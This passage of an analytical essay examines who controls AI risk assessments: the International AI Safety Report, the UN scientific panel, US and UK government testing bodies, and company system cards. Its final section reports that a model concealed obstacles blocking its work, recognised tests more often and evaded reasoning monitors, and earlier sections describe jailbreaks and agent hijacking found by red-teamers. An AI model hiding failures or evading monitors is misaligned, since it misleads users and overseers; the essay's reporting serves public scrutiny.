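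The British government is also closely involved in the daily work. Nine of the fourteen people in the 2026 secretariat came from AISI, which runs its own tests of AI models, and the other five came from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also read drafts, which is sensible because they know things that academics don't. However, the rules do not require the authors to publish reviewers' comments and their replies, which the IPCC does require. If a company or a ministry had persuaded the writers to drop a sentence, outsiders would have no way to find out.

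### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote, according to the voting record kept by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025). Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. As UN "experts on mission", members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

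Candidates and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence. The resolution does not specify which interests would disqualify someone, or who would decide. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Ukraine's delegate expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could only abstain on the entire panel, and the nominee was appointed.

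Governments have no power to approve or amend what the panel writes. The members present an annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference, and the co-chairs hear the Assembly's views up to twice a year. Delegates can raise objections at these meetings.

Governments have power over the panel's future. The resolution lets the Assembly decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the panel's terms of reference, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. The panel also depends on voluntary contributions, and the resolution requires donors to be named publicly. The donors for the first report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The IPCC's troubles suggest that governments unable to change a report's text will try to exert influence through funding and scheduling.

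Three editors from the United Nations University worked on the panel's first report. They answered to the panel on content and language, and to their university only on administrative matters. The report's note on this arrangement does not cover the nine rapporteurs, most of whom came from UN agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which run their own AI programmes.

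It is less clear how members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handle disagreement. When they were appointed, the British delegate urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The panel's July report gives the number of meetings (one in person, over three days, and more than 60 online) but does not explain how members settled disputes. Its disclaimer, which excuses members from endorsing every point, describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous". The report contains no dissenting notes, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a particular sentence or only a bare majority did.

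The two reports agree, which is better than if they contradicted each other, but it doesn't help much because the groups behind them overlap. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least four other members of the UN panel have been writers, advisers or nominees for the safety report. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, sits on the safety report's advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the safety report as a source.

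### From a dilemma to "do not wait"

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments but word it differently. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In July, the UN panel cited them and wrote in its executive summary that policymakers need evidence but that it might come too late. That sentence omits the danger of acting too early, which the report later describes only as deciding with "insufficient scientific grounding".

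António Guterres then left out the dilemma altogether. In the United Nations' transcript, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he said he would draw "a single lesson", that governments and the public will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing without shared rules. On that basis, he told governments not to wait. He did mention that the report was preliminary, and he left the room to the co-chairs out of respect for the panel's independence.

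He presented the advice as his own, but his next remark to reporters, "We can no longer say we did not know", is harder to defend. The members had listed several important things they did not know, including whether AI's effect on individual tasks will add up to faster growth and what it will do to jobs. They also called the evidence on whether rules for AI work in practice "thin". This matters for his advice because a government that follows it has to choose some rules, and the panel cannot yet say which ones are effective.

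UN official Gill went further, saying that the realities in the report were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to UN News. The panel had not verified them, as its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and much of what it reviewed came from AI companies. The UN News article also repeats the panel's forecast about AI agents and long programming tasks but leaves out the condition that the current rate of improvement continues.

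The members also came close to giving advice, although their mandate is to be non-prescriptive. They wrote that a balanced approach to governing AI would combine binding law with voluntary measures, and that platforms for talks between developers, governments and scientists are "critical". Few specialists would object to either statement, but both are about what governments ought to do, and a government that suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI could quote them as evidence.

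### The American refusals

The US government had taken part in the safety report from the start. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, was its nominee for the 2024 and 2025 editions, and a department lawyer was still on the list in July 2025, half a year into President Trump's second term. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. China stayed on the list. The Commerce Department did not explain the US decision when a reporter asked. It may have disliked something in the text or just been following Trump's general retreat from international bodies.

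The second refusal came the same month, when the General Assembly met to appoint the UN panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported.

This time the US gave reasons, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports. Its delegate, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. The delegate said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

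The US delegate objected to the UN's role. The panel had not yet met, so it had produced no work to dispute, and the delegate is not recorded as criticising any of the experts, two of whom are American. The charge of regulating doesn't really fit the panel, which can only publish reports. It fits the Global Dialogue a little better, because governments discuss cooperation on AI rules there, but the Dialogue cannot regulate either. In the terms that Cash and colleagues use, the US was denying the panel's legitimacy rather than its credibility, so better science would not answer the objection.

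The United States has the most frontier AI developers, and it has now distanced itself from both reports without having to dispute any of their findings. This matters because the industry is concentrated there. The UN panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the UN convened all 193 members in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue, with the panel's report to inform them. Most of those governments have no frontier developer to regulate.

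### Should governments approve the text?

Some researchers had expected this and wanted governments to have more control over the wording, because they thought governments would then find the result harder to ignore. These researchers all start from the IPCC as a model.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | elected scientists, from nominations | the chair | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
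| Last word on the summary | governments, line by line | the chair | the 40 members |
| What an unhappy government can do | block a sentence | comment on drafts through its nominee | comment after publication |
| Printed dissent | possible, but delegates tend to delete instead | used in 2024 | none in the first report |
| Time per assessment | five to seven years | about a year | about three months for the first, then yearly |

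*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper that grew out of a July 2024 workshop, argued that no single body could do everything. This was because rigour alone does not win over governments, which want their own perspectives represented, while including all of them takes time and may water down the findings, especially on uncertain matters such as the likelihood of future scenarios. It therefore proposed two reports. Scientists and governments would write one together at the UN, over several years and on a wide range of AI issues. Independent scientists would write the other every year, on advanced AI only, hosted by a body such as the OECD or the International Science Council.

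Pouget and colleagues warned that a scientist-led process inside the UN could dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. A year later the General Assembly set up a panel that more or less fits that description. The warning about dilution has come partly true, because the panel's report covers farming, education and culture as well as risk, although the executive summary still mentions catastrophic outcomes. The warning about legitimacy looks right so far. 117 governments voted for the panel's members, but none has had to agree to a finding.

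*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from a group at Oxford, aims to win government support without the veto that each state has in the IPCC. It suggests that 15 to 20 experts without ties to industry or government should draft an annual report, which would go to an advisory council of 40 member states elected by the General Assembly. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, which the paper compares to the reservations that states attach to treaties. The council would need a two-thirds majority for each amendment to the experts' wording, and it would approve the final report by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not.

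If all 40 states vote, an amendment under the Oxford plan needs 27 votes, so no single country could delete a finding, as happened at the IPCC's session in Berlin. Outsiders could also check what governments had changed, because the working groups behind the annual report would publish their own drafts before the council saw anything. However, 14 states could block the whole report, and rival blocs can gather that many votes. The experts also could not stop 27 states from approving a sentence that the evidence did not support. IPCC authors can refuse such a sentence, so the Oxford plan lacks the IPCC's most important protection for accuracy.

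The UN adopted neither proposal. Its early draft had a 40-member committee and a separate group of 20 experts, but the final resolution creates a single body of 40 individuals with no council of states above it.

Bommasani would rather leave governments out of this step. He thinks the safety report collects the evidence better than anyone else does. He sees getting a scientific field to agree on what the evidence means as a separate task, which nobody was doing for AI policy when he wrote, before the UN panel existed. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to try it through repeated discussions among researchers, like those among the IPCC's authors. He admits that industry is heavily involved in funding and leading the conference, but believes conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this. That seems optimistic, given how many of the researchers work for the companies whose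 products they would assess. He also disagrees with the Carnegie paper on whether several bodies are better than one. He argues that parallel efforts are usually harmless, but that a consensus has to be reached in one place, and rival versions would split the field.

The claim that governments can more easily ignore a report they never approved has some support. Saudi Arabia has approved increasingly firm IPCC statements about the human causes of warming, and there is no comparable government approval of an AI finding. Morse and colleagues mostly assume the effect, though, writing that member states' support "will increase publicity and the report's impact on policy". The American record gives good reason to doubt it, since the US approved the latest IPCC summaries and Trump still ordered the country out of the panel. Approval seems to influence governments that stay in the process, but it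 did not keep the US in, and the US is the country whose absence matters most for AI.

Requiring governments to approve the text would also do more harm in AI than in climate science. One study that the UN panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, a five-year assessment would span at least eight doublings. The United States and China would both have a veto over a text that compares their companies, chips and models. Judging by what happened in Berlin, a sentence saying that one of them has 75% of the world's largest AI computers and the other 15% would probably be deleted. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe liked the idea of an IPCC for AI risk but noted its well-known limits. They concluded that protecting such a body from pressure without losing broad participation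 is at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

Printing dissent would be an easier way to get some of the same benefit. The 2024 report included Seoighe's notes without having to remove a sentence. If the United States had explained its objections to the 2026 edition in an appendix, readers could have judged whether they were about the science, and other governments could have responded. The UN panel could start printing its members' disagreements in its next annual report without outside approval, since the resolution lets members decide its working methods. Bringing governments into the approval of the text would need a new decision by the General Assembly, whose next scheduled opportunity is in 2027–28.

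## Government AI testing bodies

Governments have much more control over their own testers, who are public employees, than over either of the international reports, whose text they cannot change. The American and British testing bodies get access to frontier models before release, which few academics do. Ministers largely determine how much of what these bodies find becomes public.

### Three names for one American body

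In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement standards agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

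By October 2026 the US government's AI testing centre at NIST had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed because Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), and not because of anything to do with testing. The old mandate, quoted on a partner page, Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, made the centre industry's main contact in government for testing "commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term still refers to ordinary AI models, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system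 that far outperforms people at almost everything, so a reader who doesn't know about the change could easily misread a federal document about "SI systems".

The centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure US "dominance" of international standards. Britain's agriculture ministry had a similar dual role when it both promoted beef and vouched for its safety.

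The mandate has no rule on who approves reports and gives staff no right to publish them. The government appoints and dismisses the director, sets the questions, employs the staff and controls publication, so it has every power a minister can have over an expert committee. The American law on advisory committees, which at least requires open meetings, covers outside advisers but not employees.

Developers also have leverage over the centre, because they give it access to their models under voluntary agreements and can presumably stop cooperating if they dislike how it treats them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to tests before and after release, and that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match Lutnick's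 directives.

### The red-teaming report and the risk framework

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, red-teaming AI systems, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a video avatar generator and a commercial security product.

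The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on the risks of generative AI, and some of the guidance's categories were too vague to use.

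NIST never published the completed report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the new administration did not need to order NIST to withhold it. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the difficulty to the past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected that the report was withheld because of political hostility to work on diversity. Another theory is that the government had lost interest in everyday harms and wanted to focus on weapons of mass destruction.

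These accounts all come from anonymous sources, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The first is the most specific and is compatible with the second, since an agency that already found it hard to publish would be quick to avoid a conflict. The report's criticism of NIST's own categories probably also made publication less likely.

The Trump administration was more open about its political control over NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change and "diversity, equity, and inclusion". It presented this as protecting free speech. The Decoder pointed out that the plan also called for the same kind of red-teaming that the unpublished report described.

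Deleting a term from a framework can have a larger effect than withholding one report, because a company that uses the framework as its checklist may stop looking for the harms that were removed and so produce no awkward findings about them. But the instruction was public and carried the president's authority, and an elected government is entitled to decide what its voluntary guidance covers. Critics could dispute the instruction the same day, whereas they could not dispute the decision on the red-teaming report until somebody talked to a journalist.

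### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed the story and linked the order to national security. A week earlier, the same outlet had reported that the White House wanted access to frontier models under a new security initiative.

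Testing bodies have a reasonable case for secrecy. A public ranking of which models best turn a software flaw into a working attack would help criminals as well as defenders, and a detailed account of the tests could help developers or attackers game them. These risks justify withholding details of a method, or results on a model that is about to come out, but they are a poor reason to withhold everything, including whether a model that millions of people already use refuses dangerous requests.

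The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An appendix table also gives scores for American models. On a test of building software exploits, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. If such scores were too dangerous to publish, NIST should have left them out. Either the order was narrower than the reports suggested or officials made an exception for an assessment of a Chinese model. An exception would be consistent with the Action Plan, under which, as NIST describes it, the centre is to *assess* American and adversary systems but *publish* evaluations of Chinese ones.

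Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In late November the centre's web page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its latest news. The centre has continued to publish guidance on methods that other testers can use, but the results of the government's own evaluations stay private. According to NIST, the centre has issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "SI-Driven Uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

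The White House was also still withholding its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

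### Staff who answer to the White House

The head of that office, Sean Cairncross, already had a role in running the testing centre. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited him and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to manage it jointly with the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the two men.

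On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader to resist this. A director had been hired and fired within days in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

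A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which showed that the centre's leadership should be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. That may be true, since a tester far from those decisions can produce excellent work that nobody reads. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

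Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They cite the arrangement itself and the missing reports, but so far have not pointed to a changed result. The arrangement is still worrying, because the officials who would see a damaging test result first are also responsible for promoting American AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said instead that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

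The informal transfer makes the problem worse because, unlike a formal one, it leaves no order specifying who approves a report. If Congress asks why an assessment has not appeared, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross can each say that the decision belonged to someone else.

### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek, and what Lutnick announced

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best place to check whether its findings are published without distortion. The first, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies.

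The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's models on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

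NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced these findings under a statement by Lutnick. Some of its wording went further than the measurements:

| What CAISI measured | How the announcement put it |
|---|---|
| Best US model ahead on almost every benchmark | "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" |
| One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks | "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" |
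| Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, in a simulation | "far more susceptible to agent hijacking attacks" |
| Three models from one Chinese company | "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" |

The third line is fair, because the announcement mentions the simulation immediately afterwards. The second refers to several American models when there was only one, GPT-5 mini. The last is the most misleading, because "foreign AI" includes French and Canadian models that CAISI had not tested, and Lutnick presented the evaluation as showing why people should avoid them. He was entitled to prefer American products, but by saying the test results "show" that this preference is right, he used the testers' authority to support his policy.

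The full report was more restrained. It described its findings as preliminary and limited to the domains tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Other coverage repeated or heightened the announcement's tone. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the study had found DeepSeek "slower", although speed is not among the key findings NIST announced. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) quoted the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. It also quoted a consultant who said the situation was "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company that the US treats as a security threat.

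The fiercest criticism came from Eric Hartford, who builds AI models without safety restrictions and has an obvious interest in open ones. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". His best point is that it failed to distinguish using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, from downloading the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running them at home, which sends nothing. The announcement counted downloads as evidence of a growing risk. Hartford also stressed that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying, after people online had claimed that it did. The tests could not have shown what the app does with data, because CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, as Ticong noted.

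Some of his other complaints are weaker. He wrote that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, whose weights are open. He objected that CAISI did not explain how it calculated cost per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), but its headline figure compared the cost of reaching similar results, which is the more useful measure. His complaint about private benchmarks is partly fair, since outsiders cannot rerun them. But CAISI has a good reason to keep some tests private, because a developer can train a model on questions it has seen.

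### Later evaluations

After the DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's announcements on Chinese models became plainer. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, does not quote a minister and reports results that complicate the political story. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, and its censorship in Spanish and Arabic was minimal. CAISI also warns against comparing these scores with DeepSeek's, since it had enlarged the question set.

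In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put China's best model "about 8 months" behind the frontier. That number is easy to repeat, so it matters how CAISI arrived at it. CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each AI model *i* a capability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

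Here σ turns any number into a probability, as in METR's time-horizon curve. A computer fits θ and δ to thousands of successes and failures, which puts every AI model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve over 90% of the tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

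The result depends a lot on the choice of tests. V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and more than 30 points behind on the other three, two of which are not public. On the third, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated its results on the rest. DeepSeek's own report, which used different benchmarks, put V4 level with models released about two months earlier.

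CAISI's figure is probably the better one. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones that favoured China, and a private test is hard to train for. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. That result must have been unwelcome to the Commerce Department, because it reversed the most useful sales point in Lutnick's announcement seven months earlier.

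CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the most carefully worded of the four reports. It says the model was "probably" the most capable one with open weights at its release, gives error bars on most results and describes the model's safeguards as "mixed". Publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, but it never refused to help in ten tests of exploit building. According to an appendix, testers switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so the public versions might score lower.

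The report also prints the developer's claims next to CAISI's results. Z.ai ranked its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that Z.ai could not have trained on. Publishing such comparisons is a good way to correct a company's marketing, and American customers would benefit if the government did the same with American companies' claims.

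NIST's announcement, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), repeats the report's executive summary almost word for word, including the hedge "probably", and mentions no politicians. The report's cover is dated 8 July, but the report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day NIST released it. Someone edited the file after its official date, perhaps only to update that figure. IPCC rules require a public list of certain late changes, but CAISI has no such rule, so outsiders can't tell whether anything else changed in those nine days.

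### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute started in 2023 and sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also staffs most of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its first chair, Ian Hogarth, described it as a startup inside the government. Its external advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, but also the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser, so the board is not very independent of the government.

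Alongside its test results, the progress report restated the government's strategy, including a "strong belief" in AI's potential and a warning that premature regulation could harm innovation. These opinions are the ministers' own and do little harm in a progress report, but a sceptical reader might wonder whether the same people would publish a finding that made regulation look urgent.

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. As with the American edits to the risk framework, a government removed contested social subjects from a technical body's work. The change probably had little effect on the published tests, because the institute's first published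 exercise, in April 2024, had covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The institute's free software library for running evaluations, Inspect, lets outsiders repeat some of its methods.

British ministers could stop the AI Security Institute from publishing a report. No Act of Parliament gives the institute a right to publish, its staff are civil servants, and the 2010 principles on scientific advice do not cover government employees. In its 2024 approach to evaluations, the institute said it would publish only a selection of results and could leave out commercially or nationally sensitive material. That exception is necessary, but ministers and officials decide how broadly to apply it. No minister is publicly known to have blocked one of the institute's reports.

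The institute's better record so far may be due more to circumstances than to rules. Britain has few frontier developers of its own, so an unflattering result about an American model does a British minister little harm, except perhaps by losing the company's cooperation. The institute also has about eight times the American centre's money. The two still work together, and NIST lists a joint test among its recent news. It is harder for one government to suppress a finding that both hold, provided the other is willing to publish it.

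### How companies use the tests

When governments publish little about their AI tests, the public often learns about them from the companies whose models were tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic posted accounts of their work with the American and British testers, which CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarised. OpenAI disclosed that its work with the American testers had found two new flaws in its agent. OpenAI's engineers at first dismissed the flaws as useless, but researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent half the time. Anthropic disclosed a jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them.

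These unflattering admissions suggest that the testing was useful. But both companies chose what to disclose and when. Readers learned about faults that the testers had helped to find and the companies had worked on, but were given no list of faults that remained unfixed.

Private partners can also publish what the government does not. In October 2026, with the centre's own reports on hold, Scale AI released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, developed under an agreement with the centre. Scale, which sells evaluation tools, ran the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Scale's policy chief saying that the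 government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That is the right division of labour, but so far only Scale has published anything from the partnership.

Companies also mention government tests when they launch a model, usually without the results. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and announced that the American and British institutes had tested it beforehand. In the next sentence it said its own evaluation had found that the model needed no stricter safeguards. Both statements were true, but a customer could easily have thought the two governments agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

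A drug's label already includes the regulator's findings when advertising starts, but the government institutes that tested Claude published their report four weeks after its launch. According to the report, American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public.

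## Company risk reports and outside reviewers

When a new AI model comes out, people who want to know its dangers depend mostly on the company that built it. Large developers publish three kinds of document about risk. A safety framework commits a company to watch for certain dangerous abilities and to add safeguards if a model acquires them. METR's *Updates* page listed such frameworks from eight companies in February 2025, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and xAI. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for one new model. A company risk report covers a period of time, so it can include models that only the company's own staff have used.

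A company's own employees write its risk reports, and its executives approve them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the "responsible scaling officer" in charge of the safety policy is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. No outsider knows the models as well as these people do. But many of them own shares in the company, and a test result that crosses a threshold can delay a product. The company also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and picks the launch dates. By contrast, the banks that settled with regulators in 2003 had to keep their bankers out of decisions about analysts' pay.

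Commercial interests can usually influence a company's risk report without anyone changing a test result. They can affect which tests staff have time to run, what the company keeps private, and which finding goes in the first paragraph of the announcement. Outsiders can check the last of these by comparing the announcement with the system card, since companies usually publish the two together.

### One launch, two documents

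OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model for difficult professional work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens by describing better results for less money. The "Safety and alignment" section comes after those on everyday work, professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, and only pricing follows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, starts with a change log and a safety overview.

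OpenAI did admit in the announcement that in two tests the new models had more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. It added that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Customers need to know about the omissions because someone who receives a finished-looking spreadsheet can't tell that the model never found the data. The system card discusses the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

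OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. To judge that claim, a reader needs two system card findings that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

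OpenAI's ratings of dangerous capabilities are also in the system card. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reached "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity, and "High" for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached "High" for AI self-improvement, which concerns how far a model can speed up AI research. Less than an hour earlier, EconoTimes had published *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), which described the cyber danger in terms of stricter safeguards that may interfere with some legitimate security testing.

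| Unfavourable finding | Where OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|
| Models more often omit obstacles that blocked their work | announcement, with a remedy; system card |
| Critical rating for cybersecurity | system card; the announcement describes the stricter safeguards |
| Astra shows more signs of recognising tests | system card |
| Astra better at evading some monitors | system card |

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) led with the performance and price claims, including that Astra scored 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. The story kept OpenAI's caveat that Fable's results left out nine tasks, probably because OpenAI had attached the caveat to the claim. This fits Adams and colleagues' finding that health news stories kept a caution far more often when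 it was part of the main claim.

The gap between marketing and evidence was much wider at OpenAI's previous big launch. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model reliably does what its developers and users intend, and nobody has a test that could rank all the world's models on that. In a shorter safety summary, OpenAI made the more checkable claim that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded its alignment section six days later, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Many people who read about the launch in its first week will never have seen that sentence. OpenAI did log the change with a date, which CAISI did not do when someone edited its GLM-5.2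 assessment.

### The public and private versions of one sentence

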